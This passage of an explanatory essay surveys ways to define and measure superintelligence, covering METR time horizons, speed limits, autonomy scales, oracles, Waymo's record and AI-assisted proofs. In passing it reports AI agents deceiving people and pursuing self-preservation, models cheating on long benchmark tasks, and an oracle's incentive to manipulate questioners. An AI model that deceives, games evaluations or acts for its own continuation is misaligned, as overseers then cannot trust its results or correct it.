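The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that a single uncaught error ruins the whole task. Real failures are less evenly spread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a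 coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

When errors cluster in certain tasks, the average success rate can be much higher than the formula predicts. Suppose a system makes no errors on half its tasks and has a 2% error rate per step on the other half. Its overall error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about half of its 500-step tasks instead of 0.7% of them. But retrying the tasks it fails will rarely help.

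Checking has a similar weakness. A second check that caught 90% of the remaining errors would raise success at 500 steps from 61% to 95%, but only if it were independent of the first. A system that has misunderstood its goal will probably misjudge its own work in the same way each time. Some errors also can't be undone, such as scanning the wrong patient.

MuZero is useful evidence because errors in its predictions could have compounded badly. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it to predict only five steps ahead, using searches that took about a tenth of a second. In Go, it still matched a search that used the exact rules when both had up to ten seconds per move. It starts each new search from the real board, so its prediction errors don't build up over the game. LeCun's argument is strongest for a system that has to commit to a long sequence without seeing any results, and much weaker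 for an agent that can run a test, read the error message and try something else.

### METR's time horizons

How far real systems get before they fail is a question for measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates it as follows:

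1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people review runs in which the agent may have cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
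4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. If h were 12 hours and b were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. Neither number is the time the AI spends working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

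METR's time horizon is relevant to planning because METR doesn't count a set of separate jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, which requires constant revision because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. But an agent can also fail such a task because it lacks technical knowledge, so a time horizon measures planning mixed with other abilities.

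*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. METR had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took at least eight hours, and it had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

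METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He says this task length doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. If the working-week figure uses METR's usual 50% threshold, the models still fail about half of such tasks.

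The doubling time is better established than the horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's earlier estimate as 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158, so 3.6 months (about 110 days) is within METR's earlier range. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

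The choice of curve also affects the estimates. In a March note on its modeling, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, then steadily harder after that. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Models also cheat on long tasks, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

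For a specialist-based definition, the choice of people to compare the model with matters more than any of these corrections. METR's professionals average about five years' experience, but they start each task without background knowledge of the project, as a new employee would. METR says that experts who do equivalent work every day would probably finish sooner. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore manage only tasks that an established team member would finish in much less time.

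Work inside AI companies suggests a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

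Naam's long horizons are reconstructions, not METR measurements, and employees may sometimes give an AI a task that nobody could complete. Even so, a factor of 33 is far larger than the uncertainty from curve fitting or human timings. The most likely explanation is that real assignments are messier than test tasks, with missing context and no automatic way to check the answer.

### Work that software can't score

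METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review. In another, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this second task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

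The philosophy task is open-ended and unrelated to software, but judging an argument doesn't require a long sequence of actions. It tests the comparison step of the planning loop, in which a system has to choose the better option without a score to guide it. Designing a test requires more planning, but it is part of AI research, which is close to the fields where models are strongest. Neither result shows how well an AI would plan a six-month clinical trial or a lawsuit. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a judge shouldn't assume that a week-long horizon in software carries over to medicine or law.

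### Changed rules, blocked steps and altered goals

Good's suggestion of shuffling the chess pieces before a game also works as a test of planning. A tester changes something that a routine would ignore and a planner would have to take into account. For the scheduling machine, the changes might be:

- **A changed rule.** The hospital starts to require a kidney test before any scan that uses contrast dye. A planner books the blood test first and moves the scan if necessary. A routine books the scan as before.
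- **A blocked step.** A scanner breaks down at noon. A planner moves the most urgent patients to another scanner and leaves unaffected bookings alone.
- **An altered goal.** The manager wants each patient to make as few visits as possible, even if some wait longer. A planner groups appointments on the same day.

The changes should be unusual, because a system may have learned a routine for common breakdowns. The tester should also include unchanged problems of similar difficulty and give human schedulers the same set. People also do worse after a disruption, so the tester should compare how much each side's performance drops. Asking the system to predict the result of each booking before making it helps locate a failure. If it predicts that the broken scanner will be working, its predictions are wrong. If it correctly predicts a long delay for an urgent patient but makes the booking anyway,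 the fault is in how it compares possible bookings.

MuZero would have mixed results on tests like these, even though it clearly plans. It copes well with a blocked move because it searches again before every turn. But if someone changed how the knight moves, its dynamics function would keep predicting the old moves until it had more training, making its search unreliable wherever knights mattered. It also couldn't switch to trying to lose, because its estimates of success all come from training to win. A system that fails a test of changed rules or goals may therefore still be planning, but with an outdated model or a fixed goal.

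To separate these cases, the tester can explain the new rule or show the system a few examples of it, then test again. A language-model agent can take in a new rule or goal from a single sentence, which is an advantage in a hospital, where both change often. MuZero would meet a definition that requires only skillful lookahead under fixed rules, but not one that requires planning under new rules and goals.

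## Testing speed and independent judgement

The specialist-based definition requires a machine to make decisions quickly as well as plan, because a schedule is useless if it is finished after the clinic has closed. The machine must also make these decisions without waiting for a person, which a fast system may not be able to do. For example, if a machine reads an X-ray in one second but a doctor signs the report the next morning, the patient still waits until morning.

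### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book separates speed from other ways in which a mind can exceed human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It is especially good at tasks that people can split into parts and work on at the same time.
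- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, though it needn't be faster or better at what they can already do.

An AI X-ray reader with a speed advantage would give an ordinary radiologist's opinion in a fraction of the time. One with a quality advantage might take all day but find signs of disease that no radiologist can see.

The guide compares a person who thinks ten times faster than normal with a group of ten ordinary people, all looking for a fact on the internet. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the time, while the group finishes only a little sooner than one ordinary person would. The guide concludes that a fast mind can usually match a comparable group, since a group loses time to communication and can't divide every task. Groups have more varied knowledge, although a single fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

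Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually create the others, for example if a fast mind designed a better one. A judge should ignore this possibility and test what the system can do now.

Whether speed alone satisfies the specialist-based definition depends on how much time the contest allows. A sped-up version of an ordinary radiologist could beat the best radiologist in the world under a strict time limit, but would probably lose without one.

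### What a thousandfold speed-up gives

A computer that ran an ordinary expert's mind at a thousand times normal speed would do a 2,000-hour working year's thinking in two hours and a 40-year career's in a little over three days. Some of this speed would improve the quality of the work, because the expert could read more, try more approaches and check every answer repeatedly.

Extra thinking time wouldn't supply ideas that an expert would never have had. A club chess player given a thousand times as long for each move would make fewer blunders but would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

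Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for experiments or other people. If thinking takes up a share p of a project, and the system thinks k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The table applies this formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to a one-year project and a thousandfold speed-up.

| Share of the project spent thinking | Overall speed-up | New length |
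|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 183 days |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 37 days |
| 99% | 91 times | 4 days |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 9 hours |

If waiting takes up more than a tenth of a project, faster thinking alone cannot make the whole project ten times faster. A system would also have to cut the waiting to meet the tenfold speed condition in Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence.

One source of delay has been called the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI may propose a new biological mechanism very quickly, but someone has to check it against the physical world, where chemical reactions take time and heavy objects move slowly. Simulation can replace some experiments, but not those on systems such as new organisms or long-term weather, which computers can't simulate precisely enough.

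A clever system can reduce these delays by choosing more informative experiments or, if it has enough laboratories, running many at once. It can do less about the wait for a hospital ethics committee that meets once a month. A thousandfold speed-up therefore helps much more in number theory, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in testing cancer drugs.

### The advantages of running on a computer

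Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. All of them can make a system faster:

- **Input and output.** Language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing.** More computing power can speed up each step of reasoning or let more steps run in parallel, though the benefits may diminish.
- **Memory.** A system can hold far more information in mind than a person can, so it spends less time looking things up.
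- **Movement between machines.** An AI can transfer to a faster computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** An operator can copy both the program and its memories, so a new copy starts work with all the experience of the original.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can pool what they learn, in some cases by exchanging the adjustments that training makes to their settings.

Hardware speed doesn't reliably predict how fast an AI makes decisions. According to *Superintelligence 5*, digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons. But an AI model may perform trillions of operations to produce one answer, so a tester has to measure how long the model takes to answer.

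Copying an AI increases the number of decisions it can make per hour without making each decision faster. If an AI takes a minute to read an X-ray, a thousand copies can read a thousand X-rays in that minute, but a patient with a collapsed lung still waits a minute. Copies also share blind spots, so a second copy gives a much less useful second opinion than a different radiologist would.

Fast input doesn't guarantee understanding either. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that humans communicate so slowly that they have to build deep internal models of the world and each other. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may not need such models, so it may never form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of these models, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

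### Ability and permission

The "Levels of AGI" grid has a companion scale for independence. Morris and colleagues define six levels of autonomy according to how people and the AI work together:

| Level | How the work is divided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Using a grammar checker |
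| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Having a model summarize documents |
| 3, Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Using AI to advance research on proteins |
| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone, not yet possible in 2023 |

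Greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users still choose which level to use. Morris and colleagues note that someone could build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone. When cars can drive themselves anywhere, people may still choose to drive for pleasure, to teach a learner or because a sensor has failed.

A level on this scale therefore describes how a workplace uses a system, and the same system could have a different level in another workplace. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, and compares the scale with two alternatives. One grades the agent's performance on tasks. The other, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grades the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The user's role also depends on the workplace,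 since a cautious manager can insist on approving the work of a system that doesn't need approval.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales instead, one for what an agent can do and one for what its organization allows it to do. They developed the scheme at ExxonMobil and compare an AI agent to an employee who could easily do a task alone but still needs approval. The agent's ability sets the highest level of autonomy it could be given, and the organization picks a level at or below that based on the possible harm, whether anyone could undo a mistake and who would be accountable. An agent that edits code may get more freedom than one that controls a chemical plant, because a programmer can restore the old code.

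For the specialist-based definition, it makes more sense to test whether a machine is able to work alone than whether it is allowed to. If permission counted, an X-ray reader could qualify as superintelligent because a hospital dropped its rule about signatures. The tester can let the machine work alone on old cases, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone, and report the hospital's rule separately. Permission matters a great deal for safety, but it isn't evidence of ability, since a careless hospital could let a bad machine run unattended.

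Independence also doesn't rule out human control. Salim argues in *What is AI superintelligence?* (2024) that a highly automated system can still give people a high level of control, and Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for a similar view. A hospital manager who sets limits on the scheduling machine and can switch it off or reverse its bookings has a lot of control without approving each booking.

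This kind of control gets harder as decisions get faster. If a system makes 100 decisions per second and a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the system will make 1,000 more decisions in that time. The supervisor has to rely mainly on limits set in advance and on being able to undo the results.

### Systems that only answer questions

An "oracle" is a system that answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Genewein and colleagues accept that an oracle could in theory be superintelligent. Good's and Bostrom's definitions would also allow it, since neither requires independence.

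The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose something similar in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations without acting on the world to achieve goals. They are worried because AI agents in experiments have deceived people and pursued goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. As a precaution, they want developers to build this non-agentic system as an alternative to agents. It could help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail against any agents that companies build anyway.

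One objection is that useful expertise often requires action. A driver can't wait for written advice about when to brake, and a doctor making a diagnosis has to order tests. Genewein and colleagues also expect economic pressure to favor agents, because human supervision is slow and expensive. They think the AI systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous.

The need for action is a strong objection in driving or emergency surgery, but a weaker one in fields where the specialist's job is to produce answers. A proof in number theory is just as valuable if a person has to submit it to the journal. An oracle could also suggest which test a doctor should order next.

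A more serious difficulty for the Scientist AI proposal is that answering questions is itself a way of acting. Genewein and colleagues describe an oracle whose only goal is to make accurate predictions. It would have an incentive to influence people to behave more predictably or ask easier questions. Anyone with access to an oracle can also easily turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out its answers. Removing a system's tools is therefore not enough to make it non-agentic, and a Scientist AI would need training that leaves it without such goals.

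Whether an oracle meets the specialist-based definition depends on what counts as a decision. Waiting for a question shouldn't disqualify it, because radiologists also wait for scans. The oracle is in practice making the decisions if a doctor routinely follows its recommendations without looking at the scans, but not if the doctor examines each scan and weighs the oracle's opinion. Someone interested in expertise could reasonably count recommendations as decisions, while someone worried about loss of control would want to require independent action.

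### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The system is narrow because it can only drive, but it steers and brakes by itself in traffic.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for an average human driver in the same cities. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused serious injury or death. These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. Among collisions with other vehicles, the reduction in injury crashes was largest at intersections, at 96%, and much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 48%.

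The company produced this comparison itself and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. But an independent study also found a large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Comparing Waymo with the average human driver is a weak test for anyone applying a specialist-based definition, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The relevant specialists would be experienced professional drivers. They would need an injury-crash rate below a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's figure. That seems unlikely in ordinary city driving, but the data don't show whether they achieve it. Morris and colleagues add that a fair comparison may need human drivers to have modern safety technology, such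 as driver assistance.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had serious trouble. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in April and May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

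On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so even a crash comparison that included freeways would not have counted them.

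These incidents show that a system can outperform average drivers on city streets and still make bad decisions in a setting that human drivers usually handle. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

Reimer also disputes that the cars are autonomous, because remote staff help them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car can request information from these staff and reject their advice. The staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A message typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US center, or 250 for a center abroad, plus the time a person needs to think. The car therefore has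 to make split-second decisions alone, while people help with slower ones.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo's staffing suggests that at most 70 of its 3,000 cars, or about 2%, get help at any moment, assuming each employee helps one car at a time. The share could be higher among cars actually on the road.

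Asking for help doesn't always make a car safer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. The car could have rejected the advice.

### Measuring speed and independence

A fair speed test compares decisions per hour at equal quality. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans an hour and gets 4% wrong, while a machine reads 2,000 and gets 8% wrong. The machine reads 100 times as many scans, but its error rate is twice as high, so this isn't yet a fair comparison of speed. If checking its work lowers its error rate to 4% and slows it to 500 scans an hour, it is 25 times as fast at equal quality. If no amount of checking gets it to 4%, the tester can't credit it with a speed advantage at the radiologist's standard.

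The tester also needs to know how often the machine needs help, because waiting for people can use up most of the time it saves. If the machine takes t seconds per scan, sends a share q to a doctor and waits w seconds for each reply, then

average time = t + q × w

Suppose a machine takes one second per scan and sends 5% of scans to a doctor, which adds a ten-minute wait for each of those scans. The average time per scan is then 31 seconds. Making the machine ten times faster would reduce the average only to 30.1 seconds, but halving the share of scans it sends to a doctor would reduce it to 16 seconds.

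For driving, the share of decisions that need help can be misleading. A car that makes ten small decisions per second makes 36,000 an hour, so one request for help per hour is less than 0.003% of them. A passenger would care more about the share of trips that need help. The count should include corrections people make without being asked, because otherwise a system that never asks for help would look fully independent.

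To request help at the right times, a system must estimate how likely it is to be wrong. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A tester can check this by grouping its answers by confidence and comparing each group with its actual success rate. But a system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to hand over. The tester should therefore also check that its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. Unusual cases need a separate test, because a driving system can be well calibrated on normal roads and overconfident at a construction site.

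Deferring to a person is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of waiting. Let c be the chance that the machine is right, h the chance that the person is right, L the cost of a mistake and D the cost of the delay. The machine should defer when

(h − c) × L > D

Suppose the machine is 90% likely to be right about a scan, the radiologist is 95% likely to be right, and a mistake does 1,000 units of harm. Asking the radiologist then reduces the expected harm from a mistake by 50 units. The machine should ask if the delay does 10 units of harm, but act alone if the patient is so ill that the delay does 100. It also has to estimate h sensibly, as the school bus case shows, because the person may have worse information than the machine.

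*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the questions of when to consult a user and which actions need approval as open problems. Morris and colleagues still expect even a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult people, so the "without waiting for a person" part of the definition shouldn't penalize every request for help. A tester can mix cases the machine can handle with cases where a person has crucial extra information, then count both the unnecessary requests and the times it should have asked but didn't. Human specialists should face the same cases, since they also consult colleagues. A machine that asks for help no more often than a good radiologist is just as independent in this respect.

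## Applying the definitions to real systems

A judge has to settle how to read each part of the definition before looking at any scores. One reasonable set of choices is as follows:

- A field counts only if people train for it and work in it as specialists.
- The system must beat the best living specialists, who may use their normal tools but not a copy of the system.
- It must be able to adapt within a task after its release.
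- It must be able to plan when the rules or the goal change.
- It must be faster than specialists at equal quality.
- It must be able to do the work without a person approving each step.

A one-field definition uses only the first two conditions. The full specialist-based definition uses all six, and the system must meet the last four in a field where it outperforms specialists. A breadth-based definition requires the system to outperform specialists in nearly every field.

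| | Stockfish (chess engine) | AlphaFold | Frontier models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fields won** | Chess | Predicting protein shapes | Parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| **Human standard** | Best living players | Top scientists, without laboratory measurements | Best specialists, on selected open problems |
| **Learning** | Before release only | Before release only | Within a task; lasting improvement unproven |
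| **Planning** | Strong, under fixed rules and one goal | None | Strong where software can check the result |
| **Speed** | Far faster than any player | Far faster than laboratory work | Weeks on a problem open since 1859 |
| **Independence** | Complete within a game | Complete once it has a sequence | Complete in one research session, partial or disputed in others |
| **One-field definition** | Yes | Yes, if shape prediction counts as a field | Yes |
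| **Full specialist-based definition** | No | No | Probably, in theoretical computer science |
| **Breadth-based definition** | No | No | No |

### A chess engine

Stockfish easily meets the one-field definition, because chess has professional specialists and Morris and colleagues rate the engine above all of them. Grandmasters normally prepare with engines, but a grandmaster who consulted Stockfish during the game would be using a copy of the system under test.

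Stockfish also does well on speed and independence. It would almost certainly beat a grandmaster even if it had one second per move and the grandmaster had an hour, and it plays without anyone approving its moves.

Stockfish fails the full definition because it stops learning once it is released and plans only under fixed rules toward a fixed goal. A judge who counted training before release as learning, and lookahead under fixed rules as planning, would have to call Stockfish superintelligent.

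### AlphaFold

The case that AlphaFold outperforms the specialists in its field is weaker than the case for Stockfish. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone, which is only part of structural biology. Structural biologists mostly find protein shapes by experiment, for example by crystallizing a protein and firing X-rays at it.

Whether AlphaFold outperforms human specialists depends heavily on which tools the specialists may use. No scientist can match it without a laboratory, but a scientist who has one can measure a protein's shape, and researchers use such measurements to grade AlphaFold's predictions. A measurement may take months. AlphaFold is far faster, but its speed counts as an advantage only for proteins it predicts as accurately as an experiment would.

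AlphaFold fails the full definition more clearly than Stockfish does. It doesn't learn after release, and it doesn't plan at all, because it outputs a protein's shape rather than a sequence of actions. Yet it has been far more useful to science than any chess engine, so the definition is a poor guide to a system's value.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Frontier models are harder to judge because their best results come from work with people. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to any given size.

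On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that a written version took up more than 250,000 pages.

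Volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself. Two of those programs have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

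The check establishes that the theorem is true, but not who contributed which ideas. The main evidence on that is Alpöge's statement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge had the plan of combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

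He singles out one of Claude's suggestions. The argument needed a substitute for a step that works in a related problem but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude were considering a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

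Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so a judge should treat his account with some caution. But an outside source, Quanta Magazine's weekly mathematics and AI column *Transformation*, also says that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required his expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an earlier Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

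The proof is therefore strong evidence that a first-rate mathematician with Claude can outperform every mathematician without it, but weaker evidence about Claude alone. A cleaner test would be to give the same model the same problem without Alpöge's ideas, or to pair it with an ordinary number theorist.

The human standard, at least, was very high. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that generations of specialists had failed to prove the hypothesis, and that the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The nearest human rival, Alessandro Maria Masullo, wrote a 940-page draft proof without AI, but Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

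This is close to the kind of evidence relevant to Genewein and colleagues' threshold, which compares an AI with a huge team of experts limited to 2010 technology. Alpöge's timeline of advances runs from October 6 to November 16, less than six weeks. But number theorists never worked on the problem as one coordinated team. Torres also reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Experts in 2010 wouldn't have had some of that work.

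AI has also produced results in this area with less apparent guidance. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported on an OpenAI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through that proof, but the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may take years to explain.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

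A result in theoretical computer science gives better evidence of what a model can do alone. It concerns two basic problems:

- **3SUM:** given n numbers, decide whether any three of them add up to zero.
- **All-pairs shortest paths (APSP):** given a network of n points, find the shortest route between every pair.

The standard methods take roughly n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. After decades of small improvements, many computer scientists assumed that no method could reduce either exponent. They used these assumptions, called the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, as evidence that many other problems were hard.

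*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. With a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1% of the steps, and the method's large overheads would make it slower in practice. The result matters much more for theory, because computer scientists had hypothesized that the exponents could not be reduced at all.

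The new algorithm multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers, when only some entries of the answer matter. It works as follows:

1. It divides the matrices into blocks and uses a formula that the mathematician Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 to replace each multiplication with smaller ones.
2. It repeats this step, which produces a branching tree of smaller and smaller multiplications.
3. It skips every branch that contributes nothing to the wanted entries.
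4. It combines the remaining results into those entries.

Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into this kind of problem, mainly to argue that the matrix problem was hard. When it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same conversions gave faster methods for 3SUM and APSP.

According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to investigate open problems in cryptography. The employee asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Claude instead developed the algorithm, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session produced 16 million tokens of output, roughly 12 million words, with no human input.

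The two researchers came in afterwards. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, connected it to known results and worked out further consequences, with help from the public version of Claude. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model verified its main results in Lean.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who are among the leading experts on fast matrix multiplication, had tried similar approaches with other formulas before this work and failed. On this problem, therefore, the model outperformed some of the best people in the field.

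*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that researchers using AI have refuted several central assumptions of this kind within weeks. According to the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to solve certain logic problems.

Specialists haven't become irrelevant. Alman and Vassilevska Williams couldn't extend their improvement from three numbers to four or more. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different method for 3SUM and extended it to five numbers, seven and every larger odd number. If Chan, Itakura and colleagues did this without AI, it shows that people can still improve on an AI's work very quickly. That would count against human obsolescence, but the specialist-based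 definition doesn't require humans to be obsolete.

### Simple questions that models still get wrong

The same generation of models makes mistakes we would not expect from a child. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people can easily understand and answer. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

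The questions come in groups of four close variants. This lets Kelly and colleagues measure whether a model can answer correctly once, and also whether it does so reliably. They tested 18 models, and the top five had these results:

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Consistently correct across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

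The lower figure is roughly what occasional random slips would produce. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. If its errors instead all fell on a few questions it could never answer, its consistency score would stay close to 97%. The top models therefore seem able to answer nearly all the questions, but not every time.

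Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising, so the test isn't a random sample of simple tasks and doesn't measure how often models fail at such tasks in general. People would also make some careless mistakes over 544 questions. Even so, a failure rate that is tolerable in a search for proofs could be dangerous in a hospital, because a mathematician can discard 99 bad attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts, while a surgeon can't discard a failed operation.

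Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helps much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found a serious weakness in vision. The best of eight models correctly answered 65.6% of its 2,876 visual questions, all of which people can solve, even though a model got credit if any of its three tries was right.

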